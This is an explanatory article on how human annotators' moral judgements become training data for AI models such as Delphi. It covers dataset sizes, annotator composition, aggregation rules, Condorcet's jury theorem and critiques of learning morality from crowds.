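# Human Annotation of Moral Examples: How Its Size, Range and Annotators Shape Machine Moral Judgement

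## How human moral judgements become training data

Human annotation of moral examples means collecting people's judgements on short written situations to train or test an AI model. The person who records a judgement is the annotator, and the judgement is the label. A label can be a word such as "wrong", a rating, or a choice between two cases. The main English-language collections appeared between 2020 and 2022. The best-known model trained on them is Delphi, a research model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington that predicts how people would judge an everyday action.

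In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) gave two reasons for teaching Delphi by example instead of by rule. Rules conflict in ordinary life, as when a lie that spares someone's feelings breaks one norm and honours another. Researchers who picked the rules would also be writing their own values into the machine. Teaching by example gives the annotators only part of the choice of values, since someone still decides which situations they see, what to ask about them, and what to do when their answers differ.

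### From a sentence to a prediction

Delphi outputs "it's good" for "helping a friend" and "it's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues give this pair in their 2025 journal article, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. The longer phrase is a compositional example, which combines an action with details that can change its moral standing. Most of Delphi's training labels came from a collection that Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) presented in *Social Chemistry 101*. Suppose someone had posted the fake-news story on a forum and the post's title had been included in that collection.

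A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, read a post's title and wrote one to five "rules of thumb" that it brought to mind. Forbes and colleagues told workers to explain good and bad behaviour as they would to a five-year-old. Each rule had to combine a judgement with an action, make sense without the post, and apply to other cases. For a post about not tipping a cashier, a rule about last Tuesday's tip was too specific and "It's rude to be cheap" was too vague.

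One worker might then write "it's bad to help a friend spread fake news", another "it's good to help your friends", and another "it's wrong to spread lies". All three follow the instructions, but only the first keeps the combination of friendship and fake news that makes the case interesting. The instructions have therefore already affected what a model can learn about that combination.

A different worker would probably then split the rule into its action and its judgement, and pick one of five grades from very bad to very good. The grade has to match the rule's verdict even if the worker disagrees with it. The worker records any disagreement in a separate field by estimating how many people would share the verdict. The label "bad" is therefore the second worker's reading of the first worker's opinion.

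Other projects ask several people about the same case and need an aggregation rule to turn their answers into one training signal. If four of five annotators call the fake-news case wrong, a majority vote yields "wrong", while a soft label keeps the shares, 80% and 20%. A strict filter might discard the case. Such filters are common. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, had several workers relabel each scenario and discarded scenarios with low agreement, and the Japanese counterpart *JETHICS* (2025) also excludes split cases. Small details of the rule can change the label. Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, counted a label as present when at least half of the annotators chose it, so a two-two tie among four people counts as present.

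The last step is training. Delphi started as UNICORN, a language model with 11 billion parameters, already trained on commonsense questions. Jiang and colleagues trained it on the moral examples in batches of 16, over about 400,000 updates, each of which adjusted the parameters to make the annotators' labels more probable. The model outputs a class (positive, negative, or "discretionary" for matters of personal choice) and a short phrase such as "it's rude". Its knowledge of what fake news is came from the earlier training, and training on the moral labels added verdicts to that knowledge.

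### Three routes into a model

Delphi used direct training, with the text as the input and the annotators' label as the target. This method is the easiest to study because each label is paired with its example. It produces a model that makes moral judgements when asked. A chatbot spends most of its time on other tasks, so developers who want to shape its conduct usually train it on comparisons between responses.

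Here annotators see two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a single score, and then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022) proposes using its moral data to build a model that penalises bad replies during training.

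ETHICS, the dataset that Hendrycks and colleagues built, contains a small moral version of the scoring step. Workers wrote pairs of situations and ranked them by how pleasant each would be for the person in it. Biting into an apple that turns out sour beats biting into a laundry pod. The model gives each situation a score *U*, and training minimises

−log σ(*U*(s₁) − *U*(s₂)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

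and s₁ is the situation that people ranked higher. If the model puts the apple one point above the pod, σ comes to 0.73 and the loss to 0.31. If it puts the apple one point below, the loss rises to 1.31. Reward models for chatbots commonly use the same formula. Only the difference between the scores enters it, so adding ten points to every situation changes nothing. This is a real limit for moral training: a comparison between two bad answers teaches a model that one is less bad, and leaves open whether either is acceptable.

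Written principles further reduce the number of human labels needed. Developers write instructions in plain language, for example that an answer should not help anyone deceive the public. The model then uses a principle to criticise and rewrite its own answers, or to choose between two of them, and the results become its training examples. Anthropic calls its version constitutional AI. Human judgement still enters through the wording of the principles, and through the earlier text and labels from which the model learned what counts as deceiving the public. Ziems and colleagues had people do a similar job by hand. After writing a rule about a chatbot's reply, each annotator revised the reply to be neutral or to fit the rule.

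### The main English collections

Social Chemistry starts from 104,000 one-sentence situations. Forbes and colleagues took 32,000 of them from titles on the Reddit forum r/confessions and 30,000 from r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask whether they behaved badly. Another 30,000 are sentences from ROCStories, a corpus of short everyday stories, and 12,000 are headlines from the advice column Dear Abby. A group of 137 workers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb based on these situations.

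ETHICS has more than 130,000 examples in five parts: justice, duty, virtue, well-being and commonsense morality. English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain supplied the data. For the short commonsense scenarios, each worker wrote one in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and one in which the narrator does not. The longer scenarios come from a Reddit forum whose users vote on the poster's conduct. Hendrycks and colleagues kept a post only if it had at least 100 votes and 95% of voters agreed. They also steered workers away from divisive subjects such as mercy killing. ETHICS labels "I broke into a building" as wrong, although a firefighter might have to do it.

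Moral Stories takes its norms from Social Chemistry and builds a seven-sentence story around each: the norm, a situation, an intention, one action that respects the norm, one that breaks it, and a consequence of each action. Crowdworkers wrote everything except the norm. According to the instructions in *Moral Stories* (2020), the character must be able to fulfil the intention whether or not they follow the norm. If the norm concerns tipping, the character should intend to pay for a meal, which is possible with or without a tip. The labels come from the writing task itself, since the worker set out to write one right action and one wrong one.

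Scruples, by Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020), also draws on r/AmItheAsshole but uses the full posts, 32,000 anecdotes in all. The task is to decide who in the story is to blame, and the forum's community supplied the verdicts. In another set of examples, the task is to decide which of two actions is more acceptable.

The Moral Integrity Corpus collects human moral judgements of chatbot replies. Ziems and colleagues filtered nearly five million questions from the forum r/AskReddit for moral and subjective vocabulary, put the remaining 217,700 to three chatbots of the time, and filtered the replies as well. They took 38,000 pairs of question and reply from a random subset. Three annotators worked on each pair independently, each writing a rule of thumb and recording whether the reply agreed with it. The 186 annotators, all in the United States, produced 99,000 distinct rules, some of which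 contradict each other about the same reply.

Unlike the other datasets, the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus records which moral concerns a comment expresses, such as care, loyalty or purity, rather than whether anyone acted well. It holds 16,123 comments from 12 forums, on American politics, French politics and everyday life. Trager and colleagues trained 27 undergraduates as annotators for two months, then gave the remaining work to the five best. A comment that urges people to spread fake news for the good of the party could get the label "loyalty", but it would get no verdict on whether doing so is right. A model trained on this corpus learns to recognise moral language, which is a different skill from judging conduct.

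Several of these collections share a source, so they are not fully independent. Social Chemistry, Scruples and the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus all include material from r/AmItheAsshole, and Moral Stories draws on it indirectly through norms taken from Social Chemistry.

### Inside the Norm Bank

Delphi's training set, the Commonsense Norm Bank, combines existing collections and is usually described as 1.7 million human moral judgements. About 1.5 million items come from Social Chemistry, 144,000 from Moral Stories, 28,000 from Social Bias Frames and 21,000 from ETHICS. Social Bias Frames is a set of online posts labelled for offensiveness. Jiang and colleagues turned each post into the act of saying or posting it, and marked the offensive and lewd ones as bad.

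Jiang and colleagues turned each judgement into several items using templates, fixed sentence patterns that restate it in different forms. For example, the action in the rule "it's bad to help a friend spread fake news" appears as a bare phrase and as a question, each with and without the original forum post as context. These four items belong to the "free-form" part of the Norm Bank, in which the model gives a verdict on an action. The "yes/no" part adds two more. One states the whole rule, and the correct answer is to agree. The other states a reversed rule, "it's good to help a friend spread fake news", and the correct answer is to disagree. Software produced the reversed rule, so no annotator judged that sentence.

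The last column below estimates the number of underlying judgements by dividing the number of items by the number of forms, using the exact counts in Jiang and colleagues.

| Source | Items | Forms per judgement | Judgements (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry, free-form | 971,620 | 4 | 242,905 |
| Social Chemistry, yes/no | 477,514 | 2 | 238,757, largely the same rules |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | 6 | 24,000 |
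| Social Bias Frames | 28,242 | 2 | 14,121 |
| ETHICS | 20,948 | 2 | 10,474 |
| Scruples (comparisons) | 28,296 | not estimated | not estimated |
| Total | 1,670,620 | | |

If the yes/no rules repeat the free-form rules, then the 1.64 million items that do not come from Scruples were made from about 290,000 separate judgements, fewer than one for every five items. This estimate assumes that every judgement went through every template once, which seems right because all the counts divide evenly. The estimate also cannot be much too low, because Social Chemistry has only 292,000 rules in total, and even if the Norm Bank used all of them the sum would stay near 340,000.

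The Norm Bank has about 21,000 items from ETHICS, but these are not the full set of about 21,000 scenarios in the commonsense part of ETHICS. Jiang and colleagues used only the short scenarios, about 10,000 of them, and each appears twice.

The templates teach a model that a statement and the matching question should get the same answer, and the team varied word endings and punctuation for the same reason. These variations add practice with wording but no new moral information. Citing 1.7 million as the amount of human moral opinion Delphi absorbed therefore overstates it by a factor of five or six.

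### Four meanings of "more data"

The Norm Bank shows that people use the phrase "more data" loosely. The phrase can refer to at least four properties of a collection, and a project can increase one without changing the others.

The number of examples is the count of items, which templates can increase with almost no effort. Situation coverage is how much of the range of morally relevant situations, and of their combinations, the examples contain. Another hundred thousand titles from r/AmItheAsshole would add many examples but much less coverage, because they would again be about weddings, roommates and in-laws. A thousand cases from hospital wards would add few examples but a lot of coverage.

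Annotator composition is who the annotators are: their country, age, education, religion, politics and moral outlook. Social Chemistry's 137 workers account for roughly 2,100 rules each on average. Had the same people gone on to write twice as many, the composition would not have changed. (The Norm Bank's annotators were mostly educated, white and American.)

Judgements per example, the number of people who judged the same item, is three for each reply in the Moral Integrity Corpus and three to five for each comment in the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus. In Social Chemistry, usually only one writer judges each rule, but Forbes and colleagues also had 50 workers annotate each of 400 rules, and *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) uses only those 400. Those 20,000 judgements could instead have covered 20,000 different rules once each. Single labels would show a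 model many variants of the fake-news case, but it takes repeated judgements of the same case to show whether 95% of people condemn it or only 60%.

Whether researchers notice a shortage of any of these depends on how they test the model. A held-out test uses examples that developers took from the same source as the training data but did not train on. The Norm Bank reserves 140,540 items for testing and a similar number for tuning. Delphi's best-known score, 92.8% accuracy, comes from a held-out test. Related examples need to stay together when the data is divided, because a model trained on a rule could score well from memory if the test set contained the same rule as a question. Forbes and colleagues divided Social Chemistry by situation, so all the rules from one post are in the same set.

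Even a careful held-out test tends to leave out whatever the training data leave out, because both are collected from the same forums, under the same instructions, and labelled by the same workforce. Hendrycks and colleagues made a "hard" test set for ETHICS by filtering out examples that superficial cues give away. This set is more difficult, but it is still a held-out test, so it tends to have the same gaps as the training data.

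An out-of-distribution test uses cases of a kind absent from the training data. Jiang and colleagues, for example, trained Delphi to detect hate speech on a dataset that people had written with a model in the loop, then tested it on Twitter messages from hate groups and their followers. The line between this and a held-out test is not sharp. The same team wrote 259 situations with extra layers of context to test Delphi on cases more complex than those in the Norm Bank, but many of its published examples of added context still concern libraries, lawns and phone calls. If a model learned from forum posts that discuss friends and never mention governments, "helping a friend spread a rumour" belongs in a held-out test, while "helping a health ministry spread fake news to prevent a panic" is out of distribution.

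## What the annotators' judgements are meant to show

Anyone who calls a moral dataset representative or complete needs to say what it represents or what purpose it is complete for. Because Hendrycks and colleagues kept only scenarios on which workers agreed, ETHICS is a reasonable test of whether a model recognises plain wrongdoing, but it cannot show how a country divides over mercy killing. Jiang and colleagues released the Norm Bank as representative of "particular participants' moral judgements", a modest claim that is easy to defend. Whether those participants are the right people to ask depends on what a developer wants the labels for.

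Completeness is harder, because there is no full list of situations to sample from. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, point out that a model like Delphi needs a training sample that represents all the situations that call for moral judgement, and they see no way to work out what such a sample would look like. A narrower purpose makes the problem manageable. For example, a hospital ethics committee could list the decisions it faced last year and draw a sample from those.

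### Three jobs for an annotator

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that annotators can have when developers train a model on human comparisons using reinforcement learning with human feedback (RLHF), the reward-model method. The distinction applies equally well to direct moral labels. Each role affects who should annotate, what disagreement means and how to combine the answers.

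On the extension model, annotators stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case themselves. The best annotator is whoever most reliably gives the answer the designers would have given. Designers can check this with examples they have labelled themselves, and they can overrule any answer they dislike. Disagreement counts as noise, and one label per case is enough because the designers' answer is the only target. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model whose developers wrote that they were aligning it "to our preferences, as the researchers". They counted it against prospective annotators if they agreed with the developers' own labels less than 75% of the time.

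The evidence model treats annotators as people who know something the designers do not. If the labels are evidence about a fact, such as whether an answer would harm someone, developers should look for annotators in a position to know it. These often include the people who would be harmed, since outsiders may not foresee the harm. When two such annotators disagree, at least one is wrong, so agreement statistics are informative and a majority label is defensible.

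Labels can also be evidence about what a community believes. A representative sample of the community is the natural choice of annotators for this purpose, although a few people with an unusually good sense of local opinion might do. Disagreement among the annotators is then part of the finding, so developers should keep it in a soft label and not treat a low agreement score as a sign of bad work.

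Under the authority model, annotators' answers count because of who the annotators are, whether or not the answers are correct. Coyne compares the annotators to a "mini-legislature". A single crowdworker has no such authority, but a group might have it if developers select its members at random to represent the public and agree to follow its decisions. Members will disagree, so the rule for combining their votes becomes a question of fairness. Majority rule is the usual default, but some philosophers are sceptical of it. Developers who remove annotators for disagreeing with them destroy the independence that the group's authority depends on.

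ETHICS left out cases such as a doctor giving a lethal dose to a dying patient who has asked for it. Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators call the doctor's act acceptable and 40 call it wrong.

| Purpose of the labels | Who should judge | What the 60–40 split means | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who know the company's guidelines well | Some annotators misread the guidelines | The designers' own answer, whatever the count |
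| Evidence about a moral fact | People with relevant knowledge, such as palliative-care staff, dying patients and disabled people | One side is mistaken | "Acceptable", if the judges are reliable enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample of a named population | Opinion is divided | 60% acceptable, 40% wrong |
| Authority | A random, representative panel that the developer has agreed to follow | The panel has to settle a dispute | The outcome under a voting rule fixed in advance |

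The training label varies between rows, although the count is 60 to 40 in all of them. Coyne advises against the evidence model where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, which leaves the extension or authority model. But people dispute whether mercy killing is such a question. A Catholic theologian and a utilitarian would give opposite answers, but both would say that there is a right one. Coyne accepts that the choice of model therefore depends partly on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true.

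A developer can avoid some of this by splitting the task, which is Coyne's main recommendation. A chatbot asked about mercy killing has to state the law correctly, describe how public opinion divides, and either give a verdict or decline to. Lawyers could check the law, a representative sample could supply the opinions, and a panel or the company could decide whether to give a verdict and what it should be. This costs more than a single pipeline, and somebody still has to decide how much each part counts.

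Coyne uses the term "self-defeat" for a pipeline whose parts serve different purposes, such as one that recruits annotators for their variety and then averages out their differences. Delphi is a mild example. Jiang and colleagues present the Norm Bank as a description of what people think. Such a description would have kept the minority's answer, but they scored the model's written answers by a majority vote of three evaluators. They acknowledge that a majority-vote gold standard is a prescriptive constraint.

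### The argument from many judges

The philosophical case for learning morality from many people comes from the political philosopher John Rawls. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he asked whether there is a reasonable procedure for deciding between competing interests. In Jiang and colleagues' account of the article, a philosopher presents a variety of moral situations to a variety of people, looks for patterns in their judgements, states these patterns as general principles, and applies the principles to new situations. Rawls never carried out the procedure. Cognitive scientists ran small laboratory versions about fifty years later, and Jiang and colleagues offer Delphi as a much larger one.

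The argument for this approach has five premises:

1. People's judgements of particular cases reflect moral views that many of them share.
2. A short written description is an adequate substitute for the situation.
3. When many people judge, personal quirks and biases cancel out and the shared pattern remains.
4. A learning algorithm can find this pattern and extend it to new cases.
5. The pattern is worth having whatever morality turns out to be. If there are moral truths, refined common sense may converge on them. If morality is a human construction, the pattern is a picture of what people have constructed.

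Jiang and colleagues state all of these except the one about written descriptions, which is implicit in the method. They add that the examples must be well curated and numerous enough.

Delphi also drops two parts of Rawls's procedure. Rawls counted only careful judgements made by "competent" judges, people with enough knowledge, reasonableness and sympathy for others' interests. Mechanical Turk has no comparable test. Rawls also wanted principles that a reader could examine and dispute, but Delphi's training produces only adjusted parameters.

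Rawls himself came to think that collecting judgements was not enough. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) his method became reflective equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes as adjusting principles and judgements to each other in the light of argument and theory. Suppose someone believes that patients may decide how their own lives end, but also that a doctor may switch off a ventilator at the patient's request and may not give a lethal injection. To make these beliefs consistent, the person must either give up the verdict on the injection or narrow the principle to a right to refuse treatment.

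*The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a narrow version of the method, which only organises one person's existing judgements into principles, from a wide version, which also tests them against rival moral theories and the arguments for those theories. A model trained on labels does neither. If the training data contain both the permissive principle and the verdict against the injection, training makes both outputs more probable without revising either.

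Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi is only the bottom-up half of Rawls's method, and in their journal article they experiment with adding the top-down half. Their hybrid system breaks a query such as "mass genocide for greater good" into parts and collects Delphi's verdicts on the parts and on paraphrases. It then adds verdicts from ten moral rules, such as "do not kill", and searches for the answer that leaves the fewest contradictions. This raised accuracy by 3.7% on morally extreme queries from users of the public demo and lowered it by 2.0% on the Norm Bank. Delphi's verdicts can outweigh a rule in a given case, but the rules themselves never change, so the system still mostly adjusts judgements to fit rules.

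### Objections and replies

Talat and colleagues first challenge the premise about written descriptions. "Stealing money if you are bored" doesn't specify who steals, from whom or how much. They cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently when reading them than when acting them out in virtual reality. It may also be impossible to say in advance which details a case needs. Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi on many examples with added context, but this helps only with the details somebody thought to add.

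Another problem is that the labels do not always record moral judgements. Delphi's answer about drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", which is sound health advice but hardly a moral judgement.

The charge about diversity is the easiest to check. Talat, Blix and colleagues' *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), an earlier version of the critique, distinguishes three meanings of "diverse": that the annotators hold different moral views, that they come from different backgrounds, or that the examples differ in content. Merging five datasets guarantees none of these. The first Delphi paper included no survey of the annotators' moral attitudes, the annotators whose backgrounds were known were mostly white Americans, and all five datasets relied on Reddit to some degree. The 2025 article concedes the point, saying that the data come from a limited part of the population and calling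 for broader collection.

The most debated objection is that description turns into prescription. A survey can report that most respondents think an action is wrong, but Delphi outputs "it's wrong", which Talat and colleagues consider a claim about what people ought to do, whatever Delphi's makers intended. Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi's outputs can be read like the results of the World Values Survey, which has asked thousands of people about their moral views since 1981 and publishes the dominant answers by country without endorsing them.

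The comparison fits what the authors intended, but it fits Delphi itself less well, because the survey reports a population and a percentage with every answer and Delphi doesn't. Most of the objection would not apply to an output such as "about 60% of American crowdworkers would call this acceptable".

Talat and colleagues also argue that diverse opinions belong in a survey but undermine a moral code, because a system that gives verdicts cannot endorse both sides of a disagreement without contradicting itself. Jiang and colleagues call this a philosophical mistake. They say that final principles must be consistent but the starting judgements need not be, since scientists also begin with conflicting data and reflective equilibrium exists to resolve conflicting intuitions. They are right about that, but they concede that Delphi does not resolve these conflicts in the way theories of reflective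 equilibrium require.

Majority voting does not do it either. Suppose three annotators have consistent views on mercy killing:

- Ana thinks that patients may choose when to die and that doctors may carry out any choice patients are entitled to make, so the lethal dose is acceptable.
- Ben agrees about patients but thinks doctors must never kill, so the dose is wrong.
- Carla agrees with Ana about doctors but denies that patients may choose when to die, so the dose is wrong.

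Three annotators decide, each time by two votes to one, that patients may choose when to die, that doctors may carry out whatever patients are entitled to choose, and that giving the lethal dose is wrong. The majority labels contradict one another, even though each annotator is consistent.

After this exchange, the premises about shared views and about learning the pattern still stand if they concern prediction. Even Talat and colleagues allow that a good model could at best reproduce the results of a poll of the same people at that time. The premise about written descriptions holds for simple cases but not as a general rule. That leaves the idea that quirks cancel out and the hope that the result may approach moral truth. Jiang and colleagues compare this to guessing the number of marbles in a jar, where the average of many guesses can be closer than a single guess. Talat and colleagues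 use a similar example, a contest to guess the weight of an ox, to argue the opposite. They argue that morality has no equivalent of the ox's weight, which anyone can verify.

### When more judges come closer to the truth

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published what is now known as the jury theorem, which gives conditions under which a larger group does better. Coyne mentions it as the reason why more annotators usually make stronger evidence, and notes that some authors doubt this always holds. In its basic form the theorem makes three assumptions:

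- The question has two possible answers, and one of them is correct.
- Each judge picks the correct answer with the same probability *p*, and *p* is greater than one half.
- The judges' errors are independent, so that one judge's mistake does not make another's more likely.

For an odd number of judges *n*, the probability that the majority is right is

P(*n*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

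where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of *n*. With *p* = 0.6, three judges get it right 65% of the time and 101 judges about 98%. With *p* = 0.4 the figures are 35% and 2%. The theorem amplifies whatever tendency the judges have, so a large group of slightly unreliable judges is almost always wrong.

A shared prejudice can push *p* below one half on some questions while the judges remain reliable on average. Suppose that each judge is right 70% of the time on four questions out of five. The fifth question concerns a group most of the judges dislike, and each judge is right on it only 30% of the time. The pattern does not depend on these particular numbers.

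| Judges per question | Right on ordinary questions | Right on questions about the disliked group | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 62% |
| 3 | 78% | 22% | 67% |
| 11 | 92% | 8% | 75% |
| 101 | over 99% | under 1% | 80% |

Overall accuracy, shown in the last column, rises with every row, so a developer who looked only at that column would keep hiring annotators. But the verdicts on the disliked group go from often wrong to nearly always wrong. Talat and colleagues give a real example of such a prejudice, hostility to Roma people, which is the majority view in some parts of Europe.

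More varied judges can help where more judges cannot. Suppose that people without the prejudice answer the fifth kind of question correctly 90% of the time, and that they make up a share *s* of a large pool. The majority tends towards the right answer once the average judge is better than chance:

0.9*s* + 0.3(1 − *s*) > 0.5, which gives *s* > 1/3.

If fewer than one third of the judges are free of the prejudice, adding more in the same proportions makes the verdict worse. In a country where only 10% of people are free of it, a perfectly representative sample gets these questions wrong. Coyne's distinction between a representative pool and a diverse one matters here. A developer who wants evidence about a moral fact has good reason to over-recruit people who see past the prejudice. To find out what the country thinks, the developer must either avoid over-recruiting them or give their answers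 correspondingly less weight.

Delphi appears to have learned shared prejudices. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property", and assumed that everyone has every right. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the 8,094 statements, and with 6.07% of those about socio-economic groups such as poor and homeless people. When the statements said "should have" instead of "have", the overall rate fell from 1.3% to 0.2%, so part of the original disagreement probably reflects how the world treats these groups rather than what people think they are owed. Some of the bias may also come from the text used to train the underlying model before any moral labels were introduced.

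The independence of the annotators' judgements is also doubtful. Most Social Chemistry rules have only one writer, so the model pools judgements across similar rules. A small group wrote those rules under the same instructions, and many of the near-duplicates must share a writer.

The most serious difficulty is that nobody can measure *p*. After a guessing contest, someone can empty the jar and count the marbles. Even if moral truths exist, a developer can check one set of moral judgements only against another, and so cannot tell which questions belong in which column of the table. Large majorities once accepted slavery, which suggests that some questions belong in the bad column. Olson argues in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* that a purely descriptive system gives ethical outputs only if it gets "lucky with ethical inputs".

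### A weighted average of humanity

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, named a target of this descriptive kind in 2025, when he said ChatGPT should "reflect that weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". The Associated Press quoted the remark in an October 2026 story, which Fortune published as *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026).

In Coyne's terms this sounds like evidence about a community's views, with all of humanity as the community. It could also express the idea that humanity has the authority to decide. Either way, the result depends heavily on the weights. Suppose that 30% of people accept mercy killing in a country of 90 million, and 80% accept it in a country of 10 million. Acceptance is 35% if every person counts equally, but 55%, a majority, if every country does.

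Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, objects to an earlier step, which is treating a religion as a source of extractable principles. AI companies have consulted religious leaders, often seeking a broad aggregate of moral ideas. Keane argues in response that this approach favours traditions that resemble a rule book, chiefly the Abrahamic ones, and distorts those whose followers do not see them mainly as systems of ethics. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher of religion at the University of Notre Dame, attended one of Anthropic's meetings and was impressed by how seriously the company engaged with religion. Sullivan's impression bears more on the quality of the conversation than on Keane's objection.

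The same objection applies to annotation. Social Chemistry's workers filled in a form with free-standing rules and graded verdicts. That form already distorts the moral views of someone whose tradition teaches through ritual or through obligations to particular people. Recruiting annotators from more countries would not remove the distortion if they all had to fill in the same form.

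## How many examples there are and which situations they cover

A developer who has settled on the annotators and the form still has to choose between collecting more examples and more varied ones. The most direct evidence comes from two experiments with Delphi's training data.

### A thousand times more data

Jiang and colleagues trained a smaller model, T5-large, on 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 30%, 60% and 100% of the Norm Bank's training items. The model was right on 86.9% of held-out examples after training on 0.1% of the items (about 1,400), and on 93.2% after training on all 1.39 million. A thousandfold increase in data therefore roughly halved the error rate, from 13.1% to 6.8%.

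If the error shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase, then for *n* training items

error(*n*) ≈ 13.1% ÷ (*n* / 1,400)^0.095

and each tenfold increase removes about a fifth of the remaining errors. Halving them once more would take some two billion items. This curve uses only the two end points, so it is a rough guide. The amount of new moral information also grew less than the item count. Because templates turn one judgement into several items, a random 1,400 items hold nearly 1,400 separate judgements, while the full training set holds perhaps 240,000, about 170 times as many. And some errors may be impossible to remove, since most labels record one worker's opinion and another worker might have sided with the model.

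An accuracy figure means little without the score for giving the same answer every time. For their two-way score on the free-form part, Jiang and colleagues merged "good" and "discretionary", so always answering "not bad" is right 66.1% of the time. In the yes/no part, half the statements are reversed rules, so a constant answer scores 50.0%. The average of these two scores, weighted by the size of each part, is about 61.5%. The 93.2% appears to be weighted the same way, because the small model scored 91.5% on the free-form part and 97.4% on the yes/no part.

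Always guessing the same verdict produces 38.5 errors per 100 examples. Training T5-large on 1,400 examples reduces this to 13.1, and adding the other 1.387 million reduces it to 6.8. The first 1,400 examples remove about four times as many errors as all the rest, probably because T5-large had already learned a great deal about friends, theft and fake news from ordinary text and needed only a small sample to learn which verdicts people attach to them.

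Delphi's published score of 92.8% does not belong on this curve because it comes from the full-size model and averages two human evaluations. People found 91.2% of the model's free-form answers and 94.3% of its yes/no answers plausible. When the model had to choose between good, discretionary and bad, it matched the label 80.4% of the time, compared with 40.6% for always guessing the same label.

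Jiang and colleagues compare the 92.8% with 60.2% for GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model that received no examples. But the GPT-3 figure is an average of two classification scores, 52.3% and 68.1%, so it doesn't measure the same thing as the 92.8%. The 52.3% is for the free-form part, where always giving the same answer would score higher. GPT-4 reached 79.5% without examples, so the gap had narrowed considerably by 2023.

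### Simple examples against mixed ones

The second experiment varied the kind of example. Jiang and colleagues wanted to compare simple situations, such as "ignoring", with compositional ones, such as "ignoring a phone call from my friend during the working hours". They used software to select the items that contained no prepositions, no conjunctions and none of a list of adverbs, which made up about 7% of the training data. They trained T5-large on this simple set and, separately, on a random 1% of the whole Norm Bank, which mixes simple and compositional items.

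| Training data | Items (approximate) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the Norm Bank, mixed | 1,400 | 86.9% |
| Simple items only | 97,000 | 87.1% |
| 1% of the Norm Bank, mixed | 14,000 | 89.7% |
| Whole training set | 1,390,000 | 93.2% |

The model trained on the mixed set made a fifth fewer errors than one trained on a simple-only set seven times as large. Training on 1,400 mixed items also worked about as well as training on 97,000 simple ones in the first experiment. This second comparison is rough, because the team may have scored the two experiments on different parts of the test set.

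Jiang and colleagues conclude that the compositionality of the examples matters even more than their number. This holds for their test, but the test favours the mixed set. If the test items resemble the training items, about 93% of them contain added detail, so the mixed set matched the make-up of the test and the simple-only set did not. A developer whose users asked only about bare actions might see the opposite result. The safer conclusion is that training examples should resemble the cases the model will judge.

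The keyword filter is also crude. It misses "killing a mosquito", where the mosquito changes the verdict, because the phrase contains none of the usual signal words. It also includes "eating lunch at noon" because of a signal word that has no effect on the verdict. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they use grammar as a proxy for moral complexity. An experiment that sorted examples by whether the added detail changes people's verdict would test the same idea better.

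### The 259 handwritten situations

The Delphi team built its 259 test situations by starting from a simple action and adding or changing its context. Delphi's answer to "Ignoring a phone call from my friend" is "it's rude", and adding "with whom I just had a fight" changes the answer to "it's ok".

Delphi's judgements moved in the same direction as people's, becoming more or less favourable, in 100% of cases. A stricter measure also counts the size of the change. If people move from "bad" to "neutral" and the model moves from "bad" to "good", the direction is right but the size is wrong. Delphi got both right in 74.5% of cases.

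Jiang and colleagues report 88.7% accuracy for Delphi. GPT-3 scored 75.4% with three examples in its prompt and 72.6% with 30. The 16.1-point lead they report for Delphi is over the lower score. GPT-3 tended to keep its default verdict as more context was added to a situation. Both models gave a negative verdict on mowing the lawn at night, but only Delphi judged it acceptable "if you live in the middle of nowhere".

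The perfect score on direction does not show that the problem is solved, because the set is small and its items come in families of variants on one action. Even if all 259 items were independent, a model with a true failure rate of about 1% could easily produce no failures. The model's builders also wrote the test. In the same paper, they report that Delphi called genocide wrong but "okay" if it creates jobs. Almost nobody's judgement would move that way, so the perfect score does not extend to situations like this one.

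### Why no collection can cover everything

Suppose ten yes-or-no details could vary when someone speaks loudly in a library, such as whether the library is open, whether anyone is studying, and whether there is a fire. Ten details give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations for this one action, and twenty give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. If the Norm Bank's roughly 290,000 separate judgements were all about speaking loudly in libraries, they could cover every combination of 18 details but not of 19.

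This calculation shows that a model cannot memorise an answer to every case, but it can still learn, because it can often work out a combination from its parts. If each of twenty features always shifted the verdict by a fixed amount, a model would need to learn only 21 numbers, a starting point and one weight per feature. Allowing every pair of features to have its own effect would add 190 numbers, and doing the same for every group of three would add another 1,140.

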